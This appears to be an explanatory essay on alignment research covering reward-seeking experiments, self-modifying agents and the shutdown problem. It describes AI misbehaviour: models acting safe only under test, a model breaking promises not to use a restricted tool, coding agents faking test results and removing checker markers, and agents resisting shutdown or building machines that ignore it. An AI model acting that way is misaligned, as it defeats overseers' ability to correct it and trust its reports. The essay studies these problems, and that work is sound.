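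The argument covers all possible programs and assumes that the principal can only watch their outputs. It does not show that trained networks contain such timers. Training would have to favor building one, and the argument about deception is meant to explain why it might. Real computers have finite memory. A system with m bits of memory and no new input must return to an earlier state within 2ᵐ steps, and then it repeats itself. A long enough trial is therefore possible in principle, but with only 300 bits it could take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

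Besides watching a program, a principal can sometimes prove what it will do by reading it, although this is very hard for a large network. The principal can also limit the planner to ten staircases that an inspector has approved, so that the worst choice does little harm.

Ordinary testing offers a weaker guarantee. If the house-builder checks the stairs for 3,000 randomly chosen houses and finds nothing wrong, it can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar houses would get bad stairs. This no longer holds if the planner can tell a test from a real job, which may require only a clue such as the date. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found in controlled experiments that language models can learn to appear safe only in situations that look like tests. In some cases, such a hidden shortcut became more common while the model's normal performance score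 stayed the same or rose.

### Reward-seeking in trained models

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether language models aim for approval from their grader, the process that scores their outputs, or for what users and developers want. Both aims lead to the same outputs as long as the grader rewards the right behavior, so the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader.

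The researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described graders who prefer one style of code and users or OpenAI leaders who prefer another. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. If the first copy used its graders' preferred style in 80 percent of its programs and the second copy used that same style in 30 percent, the gap in the grader's favor would be 50 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that the documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behave, so that the models could not just imitate what they read. The documents had to give the parties opposing preferences because, in early experiments that described only one party's wishes, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

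To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version sided with the party it was trained to please. Redwood Research had trained another version to cheat on tests, and its average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

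They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more, while their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between sets.

The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The gaps are more informative than the rates because both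 sets of documents made the early version break far fewer promises than before, perhaps by drawing its attention to honesty in general.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, examines why such a trait spreads. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked the framework on several models and training setups.

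The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that variety in the training tasks is one such pressure. In this model, reward-seeking can win if there is enough variety, even if it was very rare at the start. As a simplified example, suppose training strengthens whatever led to a success, and does this 1,000 times. With only one kind of task, a habit that suits that task could be strengthened all 1,000 times. With 100 equally common kinds of task, each specialized habit gets 10 chances, while the strategy of working out what the grader will reward can be useful in all 1,000. Hubinger's formula favors internal search in varied environments for much the same reason.

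Neither of the 2026 studies shows that a network contains a distinct optimizer. Trait Selection Decomposition applies to traits whether or not a search produces them. Højmark's experiments measure a disposition to act on beliefs about the grader. By the test that Kenton and colleagues applied to the mouse, this is fairly good evidence of an aim, since the models adapted when they learned that different behavior would be rewarded. But the experiments do not show whether the models compare plans against an explicit objective, as Hubinger's definition requires. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from inside a network that comes closer, an Anthropic finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training. But a representation can influence behavior without being the objective of a search.

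Reward-seeking also differs from the failure of the stair-planner, which pursued a different objective from the one the house-builder scored it on. The grader's verdict is the base objective in training, so a model that pursues it has learned the base objective fairly well. But the model's goal conflicts with what the developers intended, and the conflict appears when the grader makes a mistake or is absent.

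The experiments also cannot distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification, as a deceptive optimizer would. Bronson Schoen, one of Højmark's co-authors, said in the Cognitive Revolution interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug* that he doubted today's incidents come from models with coherent long-term schemes, but that a model with a real long-term goal could, in principle, behave identically to one that is only gaming a test.

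## Self-modification and trust in a successor

A house-building agent that rewrites its own planning program has an advantage over one that finds a planner by trial and error, because it can write the new program's goal itself. But this only helps if the agent wants the new program to keep the old goal and can tell whether a program more capable than itself will pursue it.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would want its later versions to keep its goal. Suppose the house-builder finishes 10 houses a year. If it changed its goal to building garages, it would finish 1 house and 30 garages. The later house-builder would score the garages highly, but the present one makes the decision and counts only houses, so it would see the change as a drop from 10 to 1. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), by Bill Hibbard, proves a version of this.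 An agent that modifies itself only when its current utility function strictly favors the change will never choose to replace that function.

### Which agents keep their goals

Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal and foresees the effects of modifying itself. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) work out what happens when either assumption fails. In their model, every action has one part that affects the world and another that sets the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step.

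"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" compares three kinds of agent. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function throughout, as Dewey proposed. An "ignorant" agent also uses its present function, but it predicts the future as though its present policy will choose every later action, even if it modifies itself.

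The paper's example is a program that plays chess by typing its moves and earns between 0 and 1 point per step. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to make its utility function always return 1. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the program would average 0.5 points per step if it kept playing properly, for a discounted total of 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5. After the change, it would have no reason to play well and might average 0.1 points per step by the original function, for a total of 1. The hedonistic program expects 10 from the change, the highest possible total, so it types the command. The realistic program expects 1 from the change and 5 from playing on, so it keeps playing. The ignorant program expects to keep playing well whether or not it makes the change, so it expects 5 either way and may or may not type the command.

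The ignorant agent shows that Dewey's rule is not enough by itself. It applies the right goal to the future, but it could still damage its own circuits because it does not connect the damage with its later actions. Everitt and colleagues think designers are likely to build such agents if they treat the agent as separate from its world, like the man playing a video game in Demski and Garrabrant's comparison.

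"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the first utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. For example, a new planning program might match the old one except after an earthquake, when it would do 50 points worse. If the chance of an earthquake is 1 in 1,000, adopting the program would lower the agent's score by 0.05 points on average, and an optimal agent would not accept even this small loss. The theorem still allows the agent to adopt a program that does equally well, such as a faster one that makes the same decisions.

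The theorem holds only if the agent knows exactly what each modification will do and chooses its first policy perfectly. Its surroundings also must not react to the modification itself, as they would if customers avoided any house-builder that had rewritten its code. The result covers only changes to the agent, so the chess program might still tamper with the chessboard software that reports its wins.

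Keeping the first goal can also be undesirable, as with the agent that avoided its user and went on collecting rocks. If the designers meant a realistic agent to learn its goal over time, it may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove a rule that makes it try unfamiliar actions, because it currently believes those actions usually lower its score.

### Why a proof-based agent cannot trust its equal

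An agent that wants to preserve its goal still has to recognize a successor that will do so. It would gain little from building a successor if it had to check every decision the successor might make. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff used the term "Vingean principle" for the idea that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose particular actions it cannot predict. The agent therefore has to reason from general facts about how the successor chooses.

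Suppose the house-builder uses a staircase only if it can prove the staircase safe in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. It plans to install a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same system. To conclude that the staircases its successor uses will be safe, the house-builder must infer "this staircase is safe" from "T proves that this staircase is safe". It would have to make this inference inside T, for staircases it has never seen.

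Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, blocks the step. It states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. With □P meaning "P is provable", Demski and Garrabrant write it as

□(□P → P) → □P.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P is true", and suppose the system can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. If L were provable, the system could prove both L and that L is provable, so it could prove P. By the assumption, P would then be true. The system has now shown that if L is provable, P is true, which is L itself, so it has proved L. It can then prove that L is provable, and P follows.

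Let P be "a staircase made of wet cardboard is safe". If T could prove that all its proofs about staircases are correct, it could prove this for P in particular, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that wet cardboard is safe. So a sound system, meaning one that proves only true statements, cannot prove that all its own proofs about staircases are correct. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, prevents the house-builder from approving a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even if both are perfectly reliable.

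The house-builder can approve a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. If System 0 is ordinary arithmetic, then System 1 is System 0 plus the axiom that whatever System 0 proves is true, System 2 adds the same axiom about System 1, and so on. A house-builder using System 52 can approve a successor that uses System 51, which can approve one that uses System 50. If it rewrites itself this way every week, after a year it will be using System 0 and will be unable to approve another successor by this method. Starting with a higher-numbered system only postpones the problem. Each successor can justify trust in fewer systems than the last, even if it calculates faster.

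The post *escaping the loebian obstacle* proposes keeping the agent's belief in its own logic outside that logic. The agent could then delegate proofs to more powerful subordinates and accept their conclusions. A reader objected that this just creates a larger system that trusts the original one. The agent could trust subordinates that use the original logic, but not those that also share its belief in that logic, so it still could not trust itself. The objection seems right if the agent has to prove the extra belief. An agent that simply acts on the belief is not blocked by Löb's theorem, but it has no guarantee that its successors deserve its trust.

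### Partial remedies and the procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways around the obstacle but considered them only a partial solution. In one, called parametric polymorphism, the agent proves that its actions are safe for κ more steps without specifying κ. Handing over to a successor uses up one step, but because κ is unspecified, the successor can use the same system as its predecessor instead of a visibly weaker one. They also described an endless sequence of systems, each trusting the next in a form weak enough to avoid contradiction, so the agent never reaches a last system.

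*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) later showed that such agents can approve successors like themselves in certain worlds described by diagrams of cause and effect. The agent must first be able to prove some helpful properties of its environment.

*Working through a small tiling result* illustrates another remedy with a program that is either offered chocolate or shown another program and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designer wants a chain of successors in which every program takes the chocolate. The obvious rule is to accept any successor that provably begins such a chain, but by Löb's theorem, a program with this rule cannot accept a copy of itself.

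The post redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that are provably good in the same sense. Suppose a program takes the chocolate and accepts a successor exactly when it finds a proof that the successor is good. It meets both conditions by construction, so it can prove that it is good and accept its own copy. To do this, it only has to show that a proof will exist whenever the program accepts a successor, without concluding from the proof's existence that the successor is good.

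Someone who wants to be sure that the whole chain takes the chocolate must still assume that the proofs are correct. The remedy is also brittle, according to the post, because the program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists, even though such a successor would be just as safe if the system is sound.

Too much trust in successors causes a different failure, which Yudkowsky named the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's only goal is that someone eventually presses a button, no matter when. Each morning it can press the button or leave it to the next day's version of itself. If it trusts that version to make sure the button gets pressed, it can justify waiting. The next day's version has the same goal and the same trust, so it can justify waiting too. Every version's reasoning looks sound, but nobody ever presses the button.

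A deadline prevents this endless delay. If the button works for only 30 days, the version on day 30 must press it, and the earlier ones can rely on that. But the number of remaining days then shrinks just as the numbered systems did. A preference for earlier success also works in this example. If pressing the button today is worth 100 points and pressing it tomorrow is worth 99, the agent presses it today. More generally, in an endless chain of trust, each link can look justified even when no one in the chain does the work. This is also why the remedies work better for a goal such as never using an unsafe staircase, which every version can check as it goes, than for a goal such as finishing the house someday.

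### Trust based on probability

Löb's theorem concerns proof, but most practical agents would settle for high probability. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. But standard probability theory does not help by itself, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such a reasoner would already know what a smarter successor would conclude from the same facts.

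Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, drops this assumption. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates for longer. The probabilities behave like prices in a market where no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. *Working through a small tiling result* and its comments explain that such a reasoner comes to trust its later self's probabilities. If it learns that its future version will give a bridge a 90 percent chance of holding, it moves toward that probability now.

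This holds only in the limit, as the inductor computes for longer and longer. Its early probabilities can be almost anything. A house-builder that has to decide this week whether to install a successor cannot wait for the limit, and it may not be able to undo the installation. Logical induction is also a theory of belief, so it does not cover how an agent should choose actions.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the choice of actions. In the paper's sense, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. An agent tiles if its earlier versions trust its later ones. Whether an agent tiles can depend on how it makes decisions, even if its goal never changes.

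In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average. After heads, paying just loses $10. A standard agent would therefore refuse after heads, but before the toss it would want to rewrite its later self to pay. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned how the coin landed. Such an agent pays after heads, so its earlier self has no reason to rewrite it.

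One version of the theory chooses a response to every possible observation in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that the world responds only to what it does and not to how it decides. This is because, for every plan that includes a self-modification, another plan produces the same behavior without one. But they find the result unsatisfying because the agent has settled everything in advance, so it never has to trust a later decision that it cannot predict.

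An older version chooses each response separately, when it is needed. This is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from the paper, an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it assigns probability 0.8 to choosing red on the other occasion, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it presses red. It would do better to rewrite itself to press green both times.

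Demski and colleagues prove that the older version also has no strict preference for modifying itself if it has no such coordination problems and meets several other conditions. A modification may change only one later response and may not force further modifications. The agent must know how it makes decisions and how valuable its best later action will be, without knowing which action that is. They compare the last condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and concede that it nearly violates the Vingean principle. They describe their theorems as sketches and expect even the improved versions to be "woefully unrealistic".

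*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned follow-up, tries to relax the chess-move condition. The paper shows that if the agent's estimate of its later action's value is off by at most ε, no self-modification can look better than the alternatives by more than ε. For an agent that keeps learning, the average error shrinks to zero, either under further assumptions about how its choices interact or if it commits to trying every option again and again.

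A low average error is weak protection against a permanent mistake. If the agent misjudges its options by 100 points in each of the first 10 rounds and never again, its average error after 10,000 rounds is only 0.1, but a bad successor installed in the third round would still be in charge. Demski and colleagues note that an agent also cannot learn from experience how good permanent changes are, because it can never observe all their consequences.

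### Small changes that add up

Goertzel (2008), in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, examines unintended changes to a system's goal. The system starts with one top-level goal and repeatedly revises its code for other reasons, such as speed. Side effects of these revisions can gradually change the goal, which Goertzel calls goal drift. The same term is used for the language models in the portfolio experiments, but their code did not change, and they apparently drifted by copying their own past behavior.

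Suppose each rewrite makes the house-builder give 1 percent less weight to safety. After 100 rewrites, safety has about 37 percent of its original weight (0.99¹⁰⁰). No single step would look alarming, and each version judges the next by a goal that has already shifted. The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' theorem would avoid this, but only because it predicts the effects of every change exactly and always judges them by its original goal. If the errors were equally likely to go in either direction, they would partly cancel, and 100 steps would typically move the weight about as far as 10 steps in the same direction.

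A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* suggested accepting a small risk at each handover, as long as the risks shrink fast enough. For example, if the risk of losing the goal is 1 percent at the first rewrite, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth at the third and so on, the goal has about a 98.4 percent chance of surviving infinitely many rewrites. With a constant risk of 1 percent, it would almost certainly be lost eventually. Each version would therefore have to be much better than the last at checking its successor, even as successors became harder to check. The post's author replied that the agent would also need a reason to trust the probabilities.

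*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes giving a system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change. Some metagoals would keep those goals stable, and others would let them change slowly. Goertzel doubts that making part of the code unchangeable would work in a system at or above human level. The rest of the system could adapt to get around the fixed part, or persuade or bribe someone to change it. A small protected section of code did stop the heuristics in Lenat's EURISKO program from cheating, but those heuristics could not negotiate with Lenat to change it.

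The stability metagoals are based on the contraction mapping theorem. If a rule for revising something always brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion, repeated revision leads to a single point where the rule changes nothing. Suppose the house-builder's weight on safety is 50 out of 100, and each rewrite halves the weight and adds 10. The weight falls from 50 to 35, then 27.5, then 23.75, and approaches 20. The goal becomes stable, but well below its original value. To preserve the goal, the designer would also have to make sure the process settles near the starting point. Goertzel only sketches the proofs, and the 2008 post also leaves open how serious goal drift will be in practice.

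### Whether an AI would want a better successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI might hold back from improving itself until it had solved its own alignment problem. People worry that a more capable AI might not share their goals. An AI that builds a more capable successor faces the same risk, because the successor might pursue different goals and could push its predecessor aside.

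How reluctant an AI would be to build a successor depends on what it expects to gain. Suppose it can achieve 100 points by itself, while a successor would achieve 300 if it shared the AI's goal and 0 if it did not. Building the successor is worthwhile only if the chance of a shared goal is above one in three. If a successor with the same goal could achieve 10,000 points, a chance of just over 1 percent would be enough. An AI that expected a rival to overtake it might accept even worse odds, since it could no longer count on its 100 points.

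The argument also assumes that the AI judges the future by its present goal and foresees what a successor might do. The hedonistic chess program would have no such reason to be cautious, nor would an agent ignorant of what its successor might do. An AI's caution makes no difference if a developer runs a program that rewrites the AI and keeps the versions that score well.

### What self-modifying agents have done

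Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design that may rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite improves its expected utility. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its system kept an archive of coding agents that all used a language model with frozen parameters. In each round, the system picked an agent from the archive, favoring those that scored well and had few descendants. That agent used records of its failures to change its own code, such as its tools for editing files. The system then tested the new agent on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

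After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The agents had made themselves better at these tasks without proving anything about their successors.

The researchers also tried to use the system to fix a fault. Some agents claimed to have run tests on their code when they had not, and wrote fake test results into the record. The researchers scored agents with a checker that relied on markers in the record of tool use, and told the agents not to alter these markers. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the fault, by removing the markers so that the checker could no longer detect the false claims. Because the archive recorded every change, the researchers could trace what had happened.

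The model's parameters stayed the same and the rewrite pursued the score that the researchers had set, so the agent did not change its own final goal. Still, the Gödel machine's proof requirement should prevent this kind of change if the machine's utility function described real honesty, while a test permits it whenever the agent can pass by cheating. The agent could also edit the code that produced the evidence against it, much as EURISKO's heuristics could edit their own safeguards.

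In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 follow-up, Wang, Piękos and colleagues report a more basic problem with choosing successors by their scores. An agent's score on coding tests can be a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve. For example, an agent that scores 50 might have descendants that never get past 52, while one that scores 45 might have descendants that reach 60. The researchers therefore look at an agent's whole line of descendants, which biologists call a clade. They measured coding ability, but the same caution seems reasonable for safety, since an agent that behaves well may still write successors that do not.

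*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines whether agents stay safe when they change by training their own models, storing memories, making tools or revising the sequence of steps they follow. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B accumulated memories of earlier programming work. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests then fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

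The agent became less careful even though nobody had asked it to and its parameters had not changed. Its memories recorded ways of completing tasks, so they gave it many examples of doing the work and few of refusing it. In another example, a customer service agent learned from its records that refunds had earned good ratings, and it began to offer refunds that customers had not asked for. These results fit Goertzel's description of drift as a side effect of changes made for other reasons, but the experiments measured behavior and cannot show whether any underlying goal had changed. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules, it refused more often, but still less than it had originally.

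## Why a correctable agent may build an uncorrectable one

An agent that protects its goal will do so even if the goal is wrong. If the owners of a house-builder find that they gave it the wrong goal, they will want to switch it off or rewrite it, but by Omohundro's argument it has a reason to stop them. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists such correction. Their definition also requires the agent to keep correction possible when it modifies itself or builds something new. Otherwise the owners could switch off the house-builder while the fifty machines it had started kept digging.

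Soares and colleagues study the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button, in a model with three steps. The agent first takes an action, such as designing its machines. Its programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally the agent acts again, either by shutting down or by carrying on. The programmers have one utility function, U_N, for normal work and another, U_S, that rewards a safe shutdown. They want to combine the two into a single function U that meets five requirements:

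1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. Any subagents or successors it builds obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects, it maximizes U_N.

### Making the agent indifferent to the button

The obvious method is to score the agent by U_N if nobody presses the button and to give it a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 100 points and the programmers press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can mislead them, which lowers this probability to 0.1 but reduces the value of normal work to 90. If shutdown is worth 0, the agent earns 50 points on average by leaving the programmers alone and 0.9 × 90 = 81 by misleading them. If shutdown is worth 200, the agent does better by alarming them.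 If this raises the probability to 0.9 and also reduces the value of normal work to 90, the agent earns 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 200 = 189 on average, compared with 150 for leaving them alone.

With these numbers, neither trick benefits the agent if shutdown is worth between 77.5 and 102.5 points. The range shrinks toward exactly 100 as the agent loses fewer points by manipulating. The right value for shutdown also changes while the agent works. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery has more to lose from shutdown than before.

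Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference keeps adjusting the reward to match. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, the agent's utility is U_N without a press and U_S + f(a₁) after one, where a₁ is the agent's first action and

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

Here E stands for an average over the cases named after the bar. The first term pays the agent for the normal work it loses by shutting down, and the second takes away whatever it expects to gain from the shutdown itself. If p is the probability of a press after the action a₁, the agent's expected utility is

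(1 − p) × E[U_N | no press; a₁] + p × (E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁)) = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

The probability p no longer appears in the expression, so the agent will not give up any normal value just to make a press more or less likely. After a press, the agent can no longer affect f(a₁) and can gain only by raising U_S, so it shuts down. Before a press, it chooses exactly as a U_N-maximizer would if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

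Because of this certainty, the agent does not care how often the button gets pressed, but it does care in which cases. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that receives 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. The agent could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay up only after heads, so the average over cases without a press would be 10, and the agent builds the arm. This breaks the third requirement. Soares and colleagues think a better method of hypothetical reasoning might fix this, but they find the failure of the fourth requirement harder to repair.

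### Machines that ignore the button

Suppose the agent has to write the software for the cranes and diggers on a construction project. It can make them stop when someone presses the agent's shutdown button, or it can leave that feature out and save a little work. Leaving it out gains 0.001 points under U_N. But if someone presses the button, the machines keep running, which loses 1,000,000 points under U_S.

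| | Machines that stop | Machines that ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if there is no press | 100 | 100.001 |
| U_S if there is a press | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction f(a₁) | 100 | 1,000,100.001 |
| Total if there is a press | 100 | 100.001 |

The agent builds the machines that ignore the button, even if it is 99.9 percent sure that the button will be pressed. The worse the machines would behave after a press, the more f(a₁) compensates the agent in advance, so the million points do not affect its decision. Soares and colleagues prove that the same happens however small the gain and however large the loss. If the programmers do press the button, the agent obeys at once. It then cares only about U_S and would like the machines to stop too, but it has built them without any way to stop them.

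The fault lies in the requirements, so a cleverer choice of f would not help. A true U_N-maximizer would take the extra 0.001 points, so an agent that behaves exactly like one until the press has to take them too. The fifth requirement therefore conflicts with the fourth whenever making machines obedient reduces U_N at all. Someone has to decide how much normal value the agent should give up to keep its machines obedient. "As much as it takes" is a poor answer, because an agent told to do that might spend most of its resources repeatedly checking that everything it owns can still shut down.

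Other restrictions can fail in the same way. If the owners forbid the house-builder to work at night, it can obey and still build a robot that works at night, because the rule limits what the house-builder does without making it care whether the neighbors sleep. The owners could add a penalty for building such robots, just as the programmers could add one for building machines without a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues distrust this approach because the agent would still want the forbidden gain and would search for designs the penalty didn't cover. They compare it to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

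### Deciding what counts as a subagent

Penalizing certain subagents also requires a definition of a subagent, and Armstrong has argued that there may be no usable one. Suppose an AI makes paperclips, but its operators may later change its goal to making staples. It can invest its money in a paperclip company and give up the right to sell the shares, which has the same effect as handing the money to a subagent that will only ever want paperclips. Or it can keep the right to sell in case it later needs to buy a staple company, which has the same effect as handing the money to a subagent that will switch to staples when told. In most simple models, a designer can turn any choice between actions into a choice between subagents, and vice versa. Armstrong concludes that the fourth requirement is really about keeping later options open.

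Wanting to keep options open is not enough, though. In another of Armstrong's examples, a flexible plan lets the AI end up with either 100 points' worth of paperclips or 100 points' worth of staples. A second plan destroys the staple company along with most of the rest of the world. It yields 101 points if the AI keeps making paperclips. If the operators change the goal to staples, the AI can still raise its staple score from −1,000,000 to −999,000. The second plan leaves a wider range of staple scores open, 1,000 points instead of 100, but it is a disaster if the operators are almost certain to change the goal.

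To reject this plan, the AI must give staples some weight while its goal is still paperclips. In the example, any weight above one-millionth is enough. Armstrong cautions that it is unclear how far the model applies. But if the argument is right, an agent with exact indifference cannot be fully corrigible, because it gives its possible later goals no weight until its goal changes.

### A safety layer in a simulated car factory

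Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tests the effect of a little of this weight. A simulated agent runs a factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After some deliberation, people press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can delay the press by lobbying, but it makes one fewer car for each step it lobbies. Without a correction, it lobbies whenever it has any power to do so. Holtman adds a correction similar to f, which compensates the agent for what it loses when the button is pressed. The agent then stops lobbying at every level of lobbying power that Holtman shows.

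Holtman next lets the agent build a second petrol-car line run by a subagent. The agent can choose a subagent that obeys a stop signal or one that does not, at the same price. An agent with the full correction is indifferent between them. An agent with only 90 percent of the correction builds the one that obeys, but it also lobbies a little.

In the machinery example with 90 percent of the correction, machines that stop are worth 90 points after a press, and machines that ignore the button about −99,910. The agent chooses the machines that stop unless a press is less likely than about one in 100 million. But it now loses 10 points from a press even with machines that stop, so it has a reason to prevent one.

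Holtman's preferred solution keeps the full correction and adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any situation in which an agent with the goal that applies after the press could no longer reach a minimum score. The penalty applies regardless of when the press comes, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby, and the agent builds the stoppable line.

However, the after-press goal counts only finished petrol cars. If the agent builds a line that makes only petrol engines, it loses no points for the line after the press, so none of the agents Holtman tested has a reason to make the line stoppable. Holtman considers penalizing every unstoppable subagent, but finds it hard to define what counts as one. For example, the agent might pay for a hobby club where people build engines for fun. After the press, the agent would presumably stop paying, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club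 or prevent the members from starting another with their own money.

Holtman assumes that the agent will meet the fourth requirement without being designed to. An advanced agent is often unsure what it will need later, so it should prefer helpers that it can stop and redirect. This is plausible for resource-intensive, general-purpose helpers, and a stop mechanism that the agent installs for its own convenience would also work after someone presses the stop button. But the agent installs one only if it expects to gain more than it loses. For example, if a control channel lowers the agent's score by 1 point and has a 5 percent chance of being needed to save 10 points, the expected gain is only half a point, so the agent will leave it out.

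Holtman has a stronger case for the agent's own later versions. Soares and colleagues placed the utility function outside the world, where nothing could change it. Holtman places it inside and finds that the agent usually protects its reward function, including the correction. A large enough bribe can overcome this protection. In one simulation, a "Bribal Cat" offers extra petrol cars if the agent deletes its correction, and the agent refuses 4 cars but accepts 6. With a 10,000-point penalty for changing its reward function, it refuses 5,004 and accepts 5,006. Holtman's proof that the agent is corrigible therefore covers only worlds where the agent can always act optimally without changing its reward function. It also remains an assumption that helpers inherit the correction.

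### Copies and covert helpers

Later work has often narrowed the problem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button and do not try to prevent or cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent about to do something catastrophic perhaps should encourage it. The paper also leaves the preservation of safety measures outside its scope.

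Thornley's proposed agents have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent might prefer building 10 houses in 30 days to building 8 in the same time, but it has no preference between either of these and building 6 houses in 20 days before a shutdown. It therefore won't give anything up to change when it shuts down. When asked whether these agents might build helpers that resist shutdown, Thornley conceded that it is hard to ensure they always prefer helpers that don't resist, but gave two reasons to worry less.

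A correctable agent can build an uncorrectable machine without training anything. If it writes a simple control program for a crane, the program will ignore a shutdown button unless somebody adds code to make it respond. The risk is probably lower when the agent needs a capable helper, because an artificial agent can copy itself perfectly by copying its parameters, and the copies will accept shutdown as it does. To make a capable helper that resists shutdown, it would probably have to train one, and would then face the alignment problem that Salib expects to make AIs cautious about successors. Developers could also watch for training more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

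The other reason is that an agent that won't use resources to delay shutdown also won't use them to hide its helpers for that purpose, so people should be able to notice the helpers and intervene. But the agent may have other reasons to hide them. Suppose the owners would insist on a stop feature that takes 10 hours to install, and the agent can hide the helpers with 1 hour of work. If the project's length is fixed, hiding them leaves 9 more hours for building houses, which Thornley's agent does care about. People must also be looking for the helpers, which is harder if the agent writes hundreds of small programs a day. Thornley's reply makes some bad helpers less likely but doesn't settle whether helpers inherit the agent's correctability.

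### Goals that accept updates

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) objects that Thornley's agents may perform worse than ordinary ones and can treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Hudson instead changes the agent's goal in two stages. The agent is first made able to refuse any update (a shutdown or a change of goal) without giving anything up, so it has no reason to use resources to prevent one. It then gets a new goal, which rewards each action by the value it would have under the old goal if the agent refused all updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them so that the agent prefers accepting to refusing.

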